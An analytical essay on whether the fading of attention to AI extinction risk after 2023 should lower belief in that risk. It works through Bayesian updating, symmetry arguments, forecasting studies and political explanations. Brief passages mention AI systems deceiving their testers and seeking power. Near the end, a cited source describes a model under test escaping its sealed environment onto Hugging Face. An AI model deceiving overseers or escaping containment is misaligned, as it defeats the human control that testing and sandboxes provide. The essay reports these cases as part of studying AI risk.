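# Whether waning attention to AI safety after 2023 should lower credence in AI risk

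## What rose in 2023, what fell afterwards, and the argument in dispute

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It does not include other harms of AI, such as job losses, surveillance and faked videos, and a person can worry about all of these and still think AI risk is remote. A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

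AI risk became a respectable concern in 2023, when prominent scientists, company heads and governments began to discuss it publicly. Some onlookers raised their credence in the risk because people with knowledge and reputations to lose had examined it and become worried. Over the next two years, many governments and technology leaders turned to growth and competition instead. The dispute is over whether those onlookers should then have lowered their credence. If they were right to treat the concern of serious people as evidence, the same reasoning seems to make the loss of that concern evidence too. But perhaps both shifts reflected politics more than AI, in which case neither should have changed anyone's credence much.

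### From the 2023 statement to the 2026 alarm

The clearest marker of the rise is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Much of its force came from its signatories, whom the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) grouped by kind. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), but no leader of Meta did. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, professors at Chinese universities,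 specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that one aim of the statement is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, a companion announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the aim of bringing the risk into the "overton window", the range of opinions a person can hold in public without losing standing. This is normalization, the process by which a fringe claim becomes one that respectable people and institutions make in public.

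Voicing concern about AI risk can become much more acceptable without a comparable change in belief. Russell had reported years earlier that senior colleagues who had not voiced concern publicly were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously." If Russell was right, some of the people who signed in 2023 had believed in the risk for years and now found it easier to say so. The jump in public statements would then overstate the change in belief, and a later drop in statements could likewise be larger than any loss of belief.

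Governments followed in November 2023, when Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A contributor to The Conversation notes that the states that signed the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged "catastrophic" risks. Official interest then cooled. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone writes that policymakers' interest "waxed and waned dramatically", and that the best illustration is the change of theme from safety at Bletchley to action at the Paris summit in early 2025. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a harsh critic of the warnings, dates the turn earlier. Her review of 2024 for Techdirt, *2024* (2024), describes an "AI panic" that had gone from the fringe to the mainstream in 2023, "reached a peak and then fell down." Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a newsletter extract from interviews that MIT Technology Review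 ran in December 2025, quotes President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks as saying that the "Doomer narratives were wrong."

*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), a podcast released on 24 March, starts from the premise that public discussion of the risk had died down. Its guest was Nate Soares, who had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky the year before. The show notes describe an open letter for a pause with more than 30,000 signatures, bills to constrain the most powerful models, and famous scientists touring the world to warn of extinction. Then, according to the notes, "we moved on". People began using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties, they got used to the product, and the conversation lapsed. The notes mention no discovery that had settled the question and no expert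 who had recanted.

Attention to AI safety resumed within six months. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Two versions of the respectability argument

The respectability argument is that AI risk is more probable because serious people and institutions came to take it seriously. In the strong version, their acceptance is evidence that the risk is real. In the weak version, it only removes a reason to dismiss the risk, namely that no serious person believes in it.

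The last entry in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, "Expert opinion", is a fairly pure example of the strong version. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, published the list in 2024. The argument is that AI researchers, forecasters and a few other groups are the people best placed to judge the risk, and that the median member of such groups frequently gives human extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability, for instance 0.4% to 5%. AI Impacts includes the objection that most of these groups have shown no skill at forecasting, and that none is known to have shown any at speculative events more than five years away.

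When the list was put to a vote on LessWrong, a discussion forum, under the same title, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one reader was surprised that expert opinion was rated the least compelling of the ten. Another pointed out that five years earlier one could have cited near-consensus among experts *against* the risk, so the present argument could hardly be much stronger. Someone replied that the experts might have failed to agree that AI is risky, and that their agreement is therefore "important evidence in favour". This reply raises the symmetry problem, because if expert agreement is evidence on the grounds that the experts could have disagreed, a later change of mind among them must count too.

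Some people treat acceptance as evidence only about when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will arrive. An Effective Altruism Forum comment on *The basic argument for AI safety* treats its arrival as likelier in decades that combine surprising progress with "a fair number of experts in the field" who take further progress seriously. One could accept this and still expect superintelligence to be harmless.

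The weak version is older, and Scott Alexander gave it in his 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Alexander recalled that around 2007 the usual response to the topic was "come back when anyone believes this besides random Internet crackpots." After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced concern, the response became that outsiders might believe it but real experts never would. A 2015 Popular Science article made this second objection in its headline, *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*. Alexander replied with a list of well-regarded AI researchers, including Russell, who had gone on record about extreme risk or machines surpassing humans. The list is little evidence that AI is dangerous, but it does show that people who dismissed the risk because experts seemed indifferent were wrong about the experts.

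A reader objected under the post that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, much as optimists about life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. This seriously weakens the strong version of the argument, since a self-selected group is poor evidence for what its members already believed when they joined. It barely affects the weak version, because self-selected experts are still serious people who hold the belief.

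Hinton's remark in the MIT Technology Review interviews is closer to the weak version than it may first appear. Hinton said the biggest change of recent years is that some of the people now calling AI dangerous are "hard to dismiss". His example was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whose standing comes from running a company. A listener ought to hear out someone who is hard to dismiss, but that person's argument may still be bad.

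People in the field also dismissed AI risk. In *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, 2023), an AI researcher recalls knowing the arguments for AI risk before 2012 and assuming that colleagues "must have good reasons not to be worried". After ten years in the field, the researcher attributed their colleagues' lack of worry mainly to culture and history.

An example with invented numbers shows how the versions differ. Suppose a reader thinks the arguments for AI risk deserve a credence of 0.05 on their merits, but lowers it to 0.01 because no serious person seems to believe them. The 2023 statement removes the reason for lowering it, so the reader returns to 0.05. On the weak version the credence stays there, while on the strong version it rises further, because the signatures add evidence that the arguments alone did not supply.

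### The symmetry challenge

The challenge to both versions is short enough to set out in full.

1. The rise counted for the risk: the acceptance that AI risk won in 2023 was a reason to raise one's credence in it.
2. If winning acceptance counts for a claim, then losing acceptance of the same kind counts against it.
3. From 2024 to early 2026 AI risk lost acceptance of the same kind. The people and institutions whose support had counted withdrew it, and their reasons for leaving bore on the danger as much as their reasons for coming had.
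4. So the fall counts against the risk, and whoever raised their credence in 2023 should have lowered it by early 2026.

Premise 2 follows from the rules of probability, so nobody on either side can deny it. People who hold the weak version can deny premise 1, premise 3, or both, while those who hold the strong version have already accepted premise 1 and can deny only premise 3.

Critics can deny premise 3 on the strong version in two ways. They can say that the wrong people left, because ministers lost interest while scientists stayed worried. Or they can say that people left for the wrong reasons, such as an election or rivalry with China. But the second reply may weaken premise 1 too, because if elections explain why ministers stopped talking about AI risk, fashion or a skilful campaign may explain why they started.

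On the weak version, denying premise 1 takes some care, because the reader with the invented numbers did go up, from 0.01 to 0.05. That reader can say that the rise only corrected a mistake about who believed in AI risk. For the fall to send the reader back to 0.01, it would have to make the mistaken belief true, so nearly all serious people would have to stop believing in AI risk. Governments changing the subject falls far short of that. Obsolete reports that the 20 safety researchers and advocates interviewed for MIT Technology Review, including Hinton and Bengio, were still committed to the cause after a bad year. The weak version therefore survives the fall fairly easily, though it never supported a credence higher than the arguments justify.

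Sceptics can reject premise 1 too. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, calls a count of like-minded experts "a poor substitute for rigorous, evidence-based decision-making", and Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, attributes the extinction story to the AI industry itself. Anyone who holds either view did not raise their credence in AI risk when attention rose, so they have no increase to reverse now that it has fallen. Weiss-Blatt, however, attributes the rise to a campaign funded by a few billionaires and treats the fall as a deserved backlash. A critic who discounts the rise because of its causes ought to examine the causes of the fall as well. The ones Techdirt lists are mostly complaints about vague and costly legislation, which are reasons to reject a bill but provide little evidence about whether advanced AI could escape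 human control.

One reader of the 2023 announcement drew almost the opposite lesson from the rise, commenting that the experts' public worry had been "a significant update" towards hoping that humanity would avoid losing control to AI. Presumably, the reasoning is that people guard against dangers they take seriously. If so, the rise made catastrophe less likely, and the fall made it more likely by leaving fewer people on guard. This argument is about whether catastrophe will happen, which is a separate question from whether advanced AI would be dangerous if nobody took precautions. Expert acceptance may be evidence of the danger while also improving the odds of escaping it. The symmetry challenge applies to the claim about danger.

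### Four things that "attention fell" can mean

People usually support premise 3 by saying that attention fell, but "attention" is vague. Attention to a claim can fall without de-normalization, which is the loss of the claim's standing as something respectable people can say. Lead paint rarely makes the front page, but people don't infer that it has become safe. It also matters whose attention fell.

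Government priority, meaning the time, money and summits that ministers and officials devote to an issue, fell most visibly. Whittlestone suggests three possible explanations, none of which is a finding about AI: changes of government, competing priorities and a sharper sense of competition.

The press covers what is new. A warning that was startling in May 2023 is old news a year later, even if everyone who gave it still believes it, so coverage can fall sharply while opinion stays the same. The podcast's "we just stopped talking" describes this kind of silence in public conversation.

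How much people fear AI is a separate question from how much they talk about it. In October 2025, five months before that podcast, a YouGov survey for Yahoo News asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Center for AI Safety cited a figure of 61% in 2023, but that was for the belief that AI "threatens humanity's future", which is easier to agree with. Because the questions differed, we can't conclude from these figures that public worry declined.

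Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. By Weiss-Blatt's account, the panic peaked and fell that same year. For the strong version, a decline among researchers would be the most damaging of the four, because their acceptance was supposed to reflect knowledge. A minister's silence is evidence about AI risk only to the extent that the minister had been repeating what scientists believed.

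## Why evidence must be able to count both ways

Premise 2 of the symmetry challenge comes from a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. Under this rule, a person's present credence equals the average of the credences they would have after learning each thing they might learn, weighted by the probability of learning it. Nobody can therefore plan an investigation that will, on average, make them more confident of what they already believe.

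### The witch trials and the proof

*Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) introduced the rule with an example from the witch trials. In 1631, Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, and a good life as proof too, since witches take care to seem virtuous. They treated fear in prison as a sign of guilt, and also calm, because witches put on a bold front. If she ran away, that was proof, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. Anyone who followed a single case would hear only one argument from each pair, and it would sound like a reason. Spee heard both because he dealt with many of the condemned.

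The proof that such reasoning fails takes two lines. Write H for a claim, E for something one might observe, and P(H|E) for one's credence in H after observing E. H can be true along with E or true without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E).

The probability that H and E both hold is the probability of E multiplied by the probability of H given E, and likewise for not-E. Substituting gives

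P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E).

The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two possible later credences, and an average lies between the numbers that go into it. So if E would raise one's credence, not-E has to lower it. Suppose an accuser starts with a credence of 0.3 in a woman's guilt and would go to 0.5 whether she is afraid or calm. The later credences then average 0.5, not 0.3. An accuser who would end at 0.5 either way should have been there before looking, and her behaviour in prison is not evidence.

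Arguments about AI can take the same form. A person who fears AI may treat a government summit as proof that the danger is real, and an abandoned summit as proof that the industry has captured the government, which makes the danger worse. A sceptic may attribute experts' warnings to marketing and take their silence as a sign that there is nothing to warn about. Each of these inferences may be reasonable alone, but no one can count both an event and its opposite as evidence for the same claim.

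### What the rule leaves open

The two possible changes need not be equal in size. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay rearranged the formula to make this plain:

[P(H|E) − P(H)]P(E) + [P(H|not-E) − P(H)]P(not-E) = 0.

The two possible changes in credence, each multiplied by its probability, must balance, so a probable small change in one direction goes with an improbable large one in the other. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Demski, 2019) describes someone who is almost sure of a universal law. Every day without a counterexample makes that person slightly surer, and they can predict this with great confidence. They also have a small chance of meeting a counterexample and abandoning the law. This case shows that a common summary of the rule, "you can't predict which way you'll update", is wrong.

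An observation E balances against not-E, which means failing to observe E. Demski warns that this is different from observing the opposite of E. If E is the rise in attention to AI risk in 2023, then not-E is a 2023 without that rise, with no joint statement by scientists and company heads and no summit at Bletchley Park. Not-E isn't Hinton and Bengio announcing in 2023 that AI is safe, or ministers losing interest two years later. Someone who counted the rise as evidence for the risk must accept that a quiet 2023 would have been evidence against it, but that alone doesn't commit them to any view about 2025.

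The later fall in attention is a separate observation, and its alternative is attention that lasted. It needs its own likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fall if the risk is serious divided by its probability if the risk is not. A ratio below 1 counts against the risk, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves credence unchanged. Premise 2 holds because it covers only the loss of acceptance "of the same kind". People who leave for reasons that bear on the danger are more likely to leave if the danger is slight, so the ratio is below 1. Premise 3 concerns whether they left for such reasons, which no theorem can establish.

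Anyone with a view about what the opposite outcome would have shown has to apply it consistently. A person who would have taken continued summits and new safety laws in 2025 as further evidence of danger must take their absence as evidence against it. Likewise, an accelerationist (someone who thinks AI should be developed faster and that safety regulation is the greater danger) who cites the fall in attention as evidence against the risk must count the alarm of September 2026 as evidence for it, unless they can show that the alarm had causes of a different kind.

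### A rise, a fall and a rebound in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows all three steps. Let H be the claim that advanced AI would probably cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control if nobody took precautions. Someone begins 2023 with a credence of 0.20 in H. They think a rise in attention like the one that followed had a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false.

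The probability of seeing the rise is then 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.36. The cases where H is true contribute 0.12 of this, so the credence in H after the rise is 0.12 / 0.36, or 0.33. If there had been no rise, the same calculation with 0.4 and 0.7 would have given 0.08 / 0.64, or 0.125. Each later step works the same way, starting from the credence calculated in the previous step.

| Step | Credence before | Likelihood if the risk is serious | Likelihood if it is not | Probability of the step | Credence after | Credence if it had not happened |
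|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in 2023 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| Fall, 2024 to early 2026 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Rebound, September 2026 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Every row obeys the rule. For the rise, 0.36 × 0.333 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 0.20. For the fall, 0.633 × 0.263 + 0.367 × 0.455 = 0.333, and for the rebound, 0.353 × 0.373 + 0.647 × 0.203 = 0.263. (The extra decimals only keep rounding from spoiling the sums.)

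The fall lowers this person's credence from 0.33 to 0.26, so it does count against the risk, but their credence is still above the 0.20 at which they started. The rise had a likelihood ratio of 2 and the fall a ratio of 5/7, and the fall would have needed a ratio of 1/2 to cancel the rise exactly. So anyone who says that the fall cancelled the evidence of 2023 is making a strong claim, that governments and technology leaders were at most half as likely to lose interest if the danger was serious as if it was not. That could be true, but supporting it would take an argument about why they lost interest, beyond the fact that attention rose and then fell.

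The likelihoods in each row also take the earlier rows as given, which matters a great deal when many people change their minds together. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a LessWrong post, describes hearing one person after another announce that they have started to believe something, without learning what convinced them. Each announcement is a little evidence. But if they all relied on the same original finding, a listener who treats the announcements as independent will raise their credence too far and should then lower it somewhat.

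The same goes for departures. Suppose ten governments drop AI safety, and someone with a credence of 0.33 applies the ratio of 5/7 to each departure, as though the ten decided independently. Their credence falls to about 0.02. If nine of the governments just followed the first, the later departures have ratios close to 1, and the credence stays near the 0.26 it reached after the first. Signatures on a statement can be overcounted in the same way, which would push credence too high, so a person who discounts the departures because governments copied each other should also ask how many of the signatories did.

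Thomas Kwa's LessWrong post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* gives a way to check whether someone whose credence goes up, down and up again is chasing headlines. If a credence obeys the rule until the question is settled, the squares of all its changes add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the starting credence. For a starting credence of 0.20, that is 0.16. The squares of the three changes in the example add up to about 0.035, which is unremarkable. Someone whose credence moved by 0.1 every month would reach 0.16 in 16 months, and unless the question was close to being settled by then, they would probably be overreacting.

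This is an average over many possible histories, so a single eventful year proves little. In reply to Kwa, a commenter pointed out that if the only evidence is the catastrophe itself, a credence should move by less than a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week. The two agreed that small, frequent changes are reasonable under many assumptions and that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, make them.

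### Carlsmith on changes of mind one can see coming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI risk in an essay on predictable updating in May 2023, three weeks before the Center for AI Safety's statement. Carlsmith had noticed that people became much more worried each time a better AI system appeared. This makes sense if the system surprised them or if they received other unexpected evidence, such as Carlsmith's example of experts signing letters and quitting their jobs. But if they had expected all of it, their credence should already have taken it into account.

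In a passage on respectability, Carlsmith imagines a person who used to say they would keep their credence in AI risk below 1% until they saw experts worrying. By 2023 the experts were worrying. Carlsmith asks how unlikely the person had thought this was, and whether it is so hard to imagine experts becoming even more worried. If it isn't, the person's credence should already reflect some of the effect that greater worry would have.

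The other passage is about someone who says the argument for catastrophe has not passed peer review and keeps their credence below one in a thousand until a paper making it appears in *Nature*. Suppose they think such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing within the next decade and admit that it would raise their credence above 1%. That possibility alone contributes more than 0.10 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, to the average of their possible future credences. Their present credence is therefore too low, even if it would drop to zero in every other case.

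Carlsmith generalizes this to show that the chance of one's credence being multiplied by x or more is at most 1/x. To prove it, let p be the present credence and r the chance that it will rise to at least xp. Those cases contribute at least r × xp to the average of the later credences, and the other cases contribute at least zero, since no credence is negative. The average is p, so p ≥ r × xp, and dividing by xp gives r ≤ 1/x. So nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

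The limit is severe for very small credences. Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million, from the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that such estimates make sense at all. Someone with that credence can give at most a one in ten thousand chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%.

The limit also applies to the reader in the earlier example, who moved from 0.01 to 0.05 when the 2023 statement appeared. A fivefold rise should have had a chance of at most 20% beforehand. If that reader had thought it 50% likely that serious people would turn out to believe in AI risk, their starting credence should have been at least 0.025 (half of 0.05), so 0.01 was too low. For anyone who moved a long way in 2023, much of the movement may have corrected an earlier mistake, in which case its size is a poor measure of how strong the new evidence was.

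Falls have no matching limit that depends only on x. A credence of 0.10 has little room below it and much more above, so a small chance of a very large rise can balance a near-certain fall. Suppose someone at 0.10 has a chance r of dropping to 0.05 and will otherwise rise to 1. Then 0.10 = 0.05r + 1 × (1 − r), which gives r = 0.90 / 0.95, so they can be about 95% sure that their credence will halve. People who are nearly certain of catastrophe have much more room below their credence than above it, and Carlsmith notes that someone at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

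A person whose credence in AI risk was 0.10 in the summer of 2023 could consistently have said that they would probably be less worried by 2026. But they would also have had to say what would make them more worried, and by how much. If they were 90% sure that their credence would fall to 0.05, it had to average 0.55 in the remaining 10% of cases. Someone who expected to become less worried, and could name nothing that would make them more worried, was too worried in 2023.

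Carlsmith also criticises a worrier, overheard in 2018, who would accept empirical arguments for worrying more but only abstract arguments for worrying less. This resembles the accusers' position in Spee's account, because events could increase the worry but never reduce it.

Carlsmith warns in the essay against relying too heavily on this reasoning, because real people don't have a full set of possible later credences. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, then soon more than doubled it. Under the limit, an increase that large should have seemed less than 50% likely. New evidence may have justified it. Carlsmith's alternative explanation is that the first estimate was wrong, and the essay's advice is to admit this rather than let an old estimate lower a better one. A change that breaks the limit is a sign that something went wrong, but it doesn't show which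 of the two credences was mistaken.

### When everyone saw the fall coming

One reply to the symmetry challenge is that the fall in attention was predictable. News fades, politicians move on, and anyone could have said in 2023 that the summits would not hold their attention for long. On this view, if everyone already expected the fall, it gave them no new evidence when it happened.

A forecaster's possible updates should average out to zero, but the news that actually arrives can still change their estimate, even if they expected it. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, considers a forecaster who in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Because Macron is the favourite, the forecaster expects the next piece of news to be good for him. They might go up to 63% if it is and down to 54% if it isn't, which averages to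 60% if good news has a two-thirds chance. Good news was likely but not certain, so the forecaster should still raise their estimate when it arrives. Lewis says people should update on evidence they expected, so long as they "weren't certain" of it.

The fall in the worked example had a probability of 0.63 before it happened, and it still lowered the credence from 0.33 to 0.26. The reply has more force against a fall that was almost sure to come. Suppose the probability of a fall had been 0.90 if the risk is serious and 0.95 if it is not. The person would have been 93% sure of the fall, and it would have lowered their credence only from 0.33 to 0.32, while lasting attention would have raised it to 0.50. Anyone who dismisses the fall because it was nearly inevitable should therefore be ready to say that lasting attention would have raised their credence substantially. The exception is a person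 who thinks the fall was equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous, for whom neither the fall nor lasting attention would be evidence.

Lewis's argument also explains why an estimate that falls slowly and then jumps need not show bad judgement. A good forecaster asked whether a war will break out by a certain date lowers the estimate a little each quiet week and raises it sharply if fighting starts. Likewise, a person who thinks evidence of danger from AI would mostly arrive in bursts, through accidents or alarming tests, should grow slightly calmer each month without such an event. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes the reverse case of someone who believes that either researchers will eventually work out how to make AI safe or there will be a catastrophe. That person grows a little more worried each month without a solution, and would become much less worried at once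 if somebody found one.

### Likelihoods that nobody wrote down

In May 2023, hardly anyone wrote down how likely a later loss of interest would be if AI was dangerous, and how likely it would be if AI was not. People who estimate those likelihoods now already know what happened, so they can choose numbers that support the conclusion they prefer. This weakens the worked example and every argument like it. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance, because afterwards people hear only the prediction for the outcome that occurred.

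But people can apply the rule without exact numbers. If someone says the 2023 statement made them more worried, they imply that its likelihood ratio was above 1, and so that its absence would have made them less worried. To judge the later fall in attention, they can imagine that the 2025 Paris summit had instead ended in a binding safety treaty, and ask themselves honestly whether they would have cited it as a sign that the danger was real. If so, they can't dismiss what did happen in Paris.

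Some people have also said in advance what would change their estimate of AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly specialists in AI and in risks to humanity's survival, and asked each which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters, nearly all of them superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and what their estimate of extinction risk would become if it happened and if it did not. The researchers scored each question by how much its answer would change that estimate on average. The top five questions in their comparison with popular questions from forecasting websites included whether AI would cause mass deaths and whether an AI system's makers would have to shut it down for seeking power. None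 of the five was about how much governments or the press were discussing the risk.

The sample was tiny and many of the forecasts were snap judgements, so the ranking is only suggestive. No one yet knows whether the forecasters will change their estimates as they said they would, because the first questions come due in 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants discussed AI risk for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics' median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%, and the concerned participants' was 25%. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

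The median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their risk estimates by 2030, and would have lowered their own estimate to 6% in that case. The same event would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate, but the median sceptic would have moved to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to put extinction at 5% or more. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance, which is within Carlsmith's limit of 10% for a tenfold rise. Both groups had thus agreed in advance that a shift in opinion can be evidence if it occurs among people whose judgement they trust.

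Some participants worried less because attention had risen. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during those eight weeks, and three of them gave society's response as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because so many leading figures were speaking publicly about the danger. Like the reader who found hope in the experts' public worry, these participants were estimating whether a catastrophe would happen. By their own reasoning, the fall in attention after 2023 should have raised their estimates again.

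One question in the project anticipated part of what came next. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2030, AI would become a partisan issue in the United States, with supporters of one party at least twice as likely as supporters of the other to call it a top priority. Both groups put the chance at 20%. Learning the answer would not have changed the median participant's estimate of AI risk in either group.

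## How political causes change the weight of a rise or a fall

Danger can produce attention fairly directly. If advanced AI is hard to control, researchers will tend to find signs of this, such as systems that deceive their testers or gain abilities nobody expected. Some researchers become worried and tell ministers and journalists, who pass the worry on to the public. Researchers can misread the signs and journalists can misquote the researchers, but attention that comes about this way is still more likely if the danger is real.

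Attention can also change for reasons that have little to do with danger. An election can bring in ministers who dislike regulation, and rivalry with China can make any delay look like a concession. Companies that need money may promote the power of their products, or fight rules that would raise their costs. A product launch can get millions of people thinking about AI at once, as ChatGPT did after OpenAI released it in November 2022.

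Both kinds of cause appear in Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an essay for investors about why the safety debate had cooled by the time Donald Trump was preparing to return to the White House. Some of its explanations concern evidence. Much of the new safety research "isn't that scary", many predictions of dangerous abilities had not come true, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were still too brittle for most sophisticated misuse. Others concern politics and money. Companies trying to raise funds do not welcome regulation, and nobody wanted to seem opposed to American technological progress under the new president. The essay also notes that safety campaigners had won much of what they wanted, including government institutes that test new models. Campaigners may well go quiet after such successes, and that is not evidence that they were wrong to ask for these measures.

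### The smoke alarm and the burnt toast

Suppose a smoke alarm goes off. Someone upstairs thinks there may be a fire, comes down and finds burnt toast. The toast would have set off the alarm with or without a fire, so the alarm no longer gives them much reason to believe there is one. This is called explaining away, where learning of one cause of an observation weakens the observation's support for another possible cause. Their credence in a fire returns to roughly what it was before the alarm, but not to zero, because burnt toast doesn't rule out a fire elsewhere in the house.

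Now suppose a neighbour phones to say that the alarm is ringing. The call is evidence of a fire if the owner is at work, but it adds nothing if the owner is in the kitchen and can hear the alarm, because the neighbour knows only about the alarm. When knowing one fact removes the evidential value of another, the first is said to screen off the second.

If a minister takes a view of AI risk from scientists, the minister's speeches add little for someone who already knows what the scientists believe. The scientists' beliefs also matter less to someone who has examined their evidence, though they still matter somewhat, since a specialist may know of counterevidence that an outsider has missed. New evidence can also make old reassurance less informative. If some people relaxed in 2024 because agents were brittle, we learn very little from their calm now that we can look at what agents do. Ball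 (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, describes a model under test at OpenAI that got out of its sealed environment and into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball blames the company's poor security, but brittleness clearly didn't stop the model from getting out.

How a fact came about, and how someone learned it, can change what they should infer from it. In an example from *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026), Al and Betty each toss a coin, and an onlooker learns that at least one landed heads. If the onlooker learns this from a sign that reveals nothing else, the chance that both landed heads is one in three. If the onlooker instead sees one coin land heads, without being able to tell whose it is, while a curtain hides the other, the chance is one in two. Yablo uses such cases to argue for changing the standard rule for updating.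 A defender of the rule can reply that the second onlooker has more evidence, namely what they saw, and Yablo allows that there is nothing definitively wrong with this reply. On either account, someone who knows why attention fell should take the reason into account when updating on the fall.

### Discounting both shifts, or only one

The person in the three-step example started with a credence of 0.20, gave the rise a likelihood ratio of 2 and the fall a ratio of 5/7, and ended at 0.26 by early 2026. Those ratios did not account for known political causes.

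Suppose this person now takes into account that a change of government made a fall likely anyway, with a probability of 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.95 if it is not. The fall's ratio is then 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, which makes it nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose also that ChatGPT made a rise likely anyway, with a probability of 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.8 if it is not. The rise's ratio drops from 2 to 1.125. The rise then takes the credence from 0.20 to

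0.20 × 0.9 / (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 = 0.22,

and the fall takes it back to 0.21. After three years of headlines, this person's credence has moved by one percentage point.

Someone could also discount one shift and take the other at full weight. All four combinations start from 0.20:

| | Fall at full weight | Fall discounted |
|---|---|---|
| **Rise at full weight** | 0.26 | 0.32 |
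| **Rise discounted** | 0.17 | 0.21 |

A worried person who says that scientists drove the rise and politicians drove the fall ends with a credence of 0.32. If ChatGPT drove the rise as strongly as the election drove the fall, their credence should be 0.21, so their double standard makes it 0.11 too high. Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. One who attributes the rise to a well-funded campaign, as Weiss-Blatt does, but takes the fall at face value ends at 0.17, which is 0.04 too low.

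Unequal discounts are sometimes right, because one political cause can be stronger than another. But naming a cause is not enough to justify a discount. The change of government makes the fall uninformative only if ministers would have lost interest even in a serious danger. Suppose the probability of a fall was 0.5 if the danger was serious and 0.95 if it was not. The fall then lowers a credence of 0.33 to 0.21, which is a larger drop than before the election was taken into account. If official interest fell just as far in countries that had no change of government, the election was not the main cause.

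The launch of ChatGPT may seem a harmless explanation for the rise in attention to AI risk, but it may also be connected to the risk itself. ChatGPT showed that machines could do things many people had expected to take decades longer. If that makes the risk more probable, the launch should raise credence in AI risk regardless of how the public reacted.

Suppose ChatGPT's launch was 1.25 times as probable if the risk is serious as if it is not. The launch then raises the credence from 0.20 to 0.24, and the discounted rise and fall in attention bring it to 0.25, instead of 0.21 without the launch. The extra 0.04 comes from ChatGPT's capabilities, and public excitement about it adds almost nothing. The fall in attention does not remove this increase, because ChatGPT did not become less capable when governments changed. The ratio does not have to be above 1, however. ChatGPT was impressive, but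 it mostly did what people asked in plain English, which could reasonably have reassured someone who had expected capable machines to be wilful.

### What a bad cause does to a belief

Saying that people took up a view because of fashion, money or an election is a way of debunking it. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* defines this as challenging a belief by pointing to how it was formed instead of presenting counterevidence. In its example, a person who believes that sunlight is extremely dangerous learns that they have a virus that makes its hosts believe this. They should abandon the belief, although they have learned nothing about sunlight.

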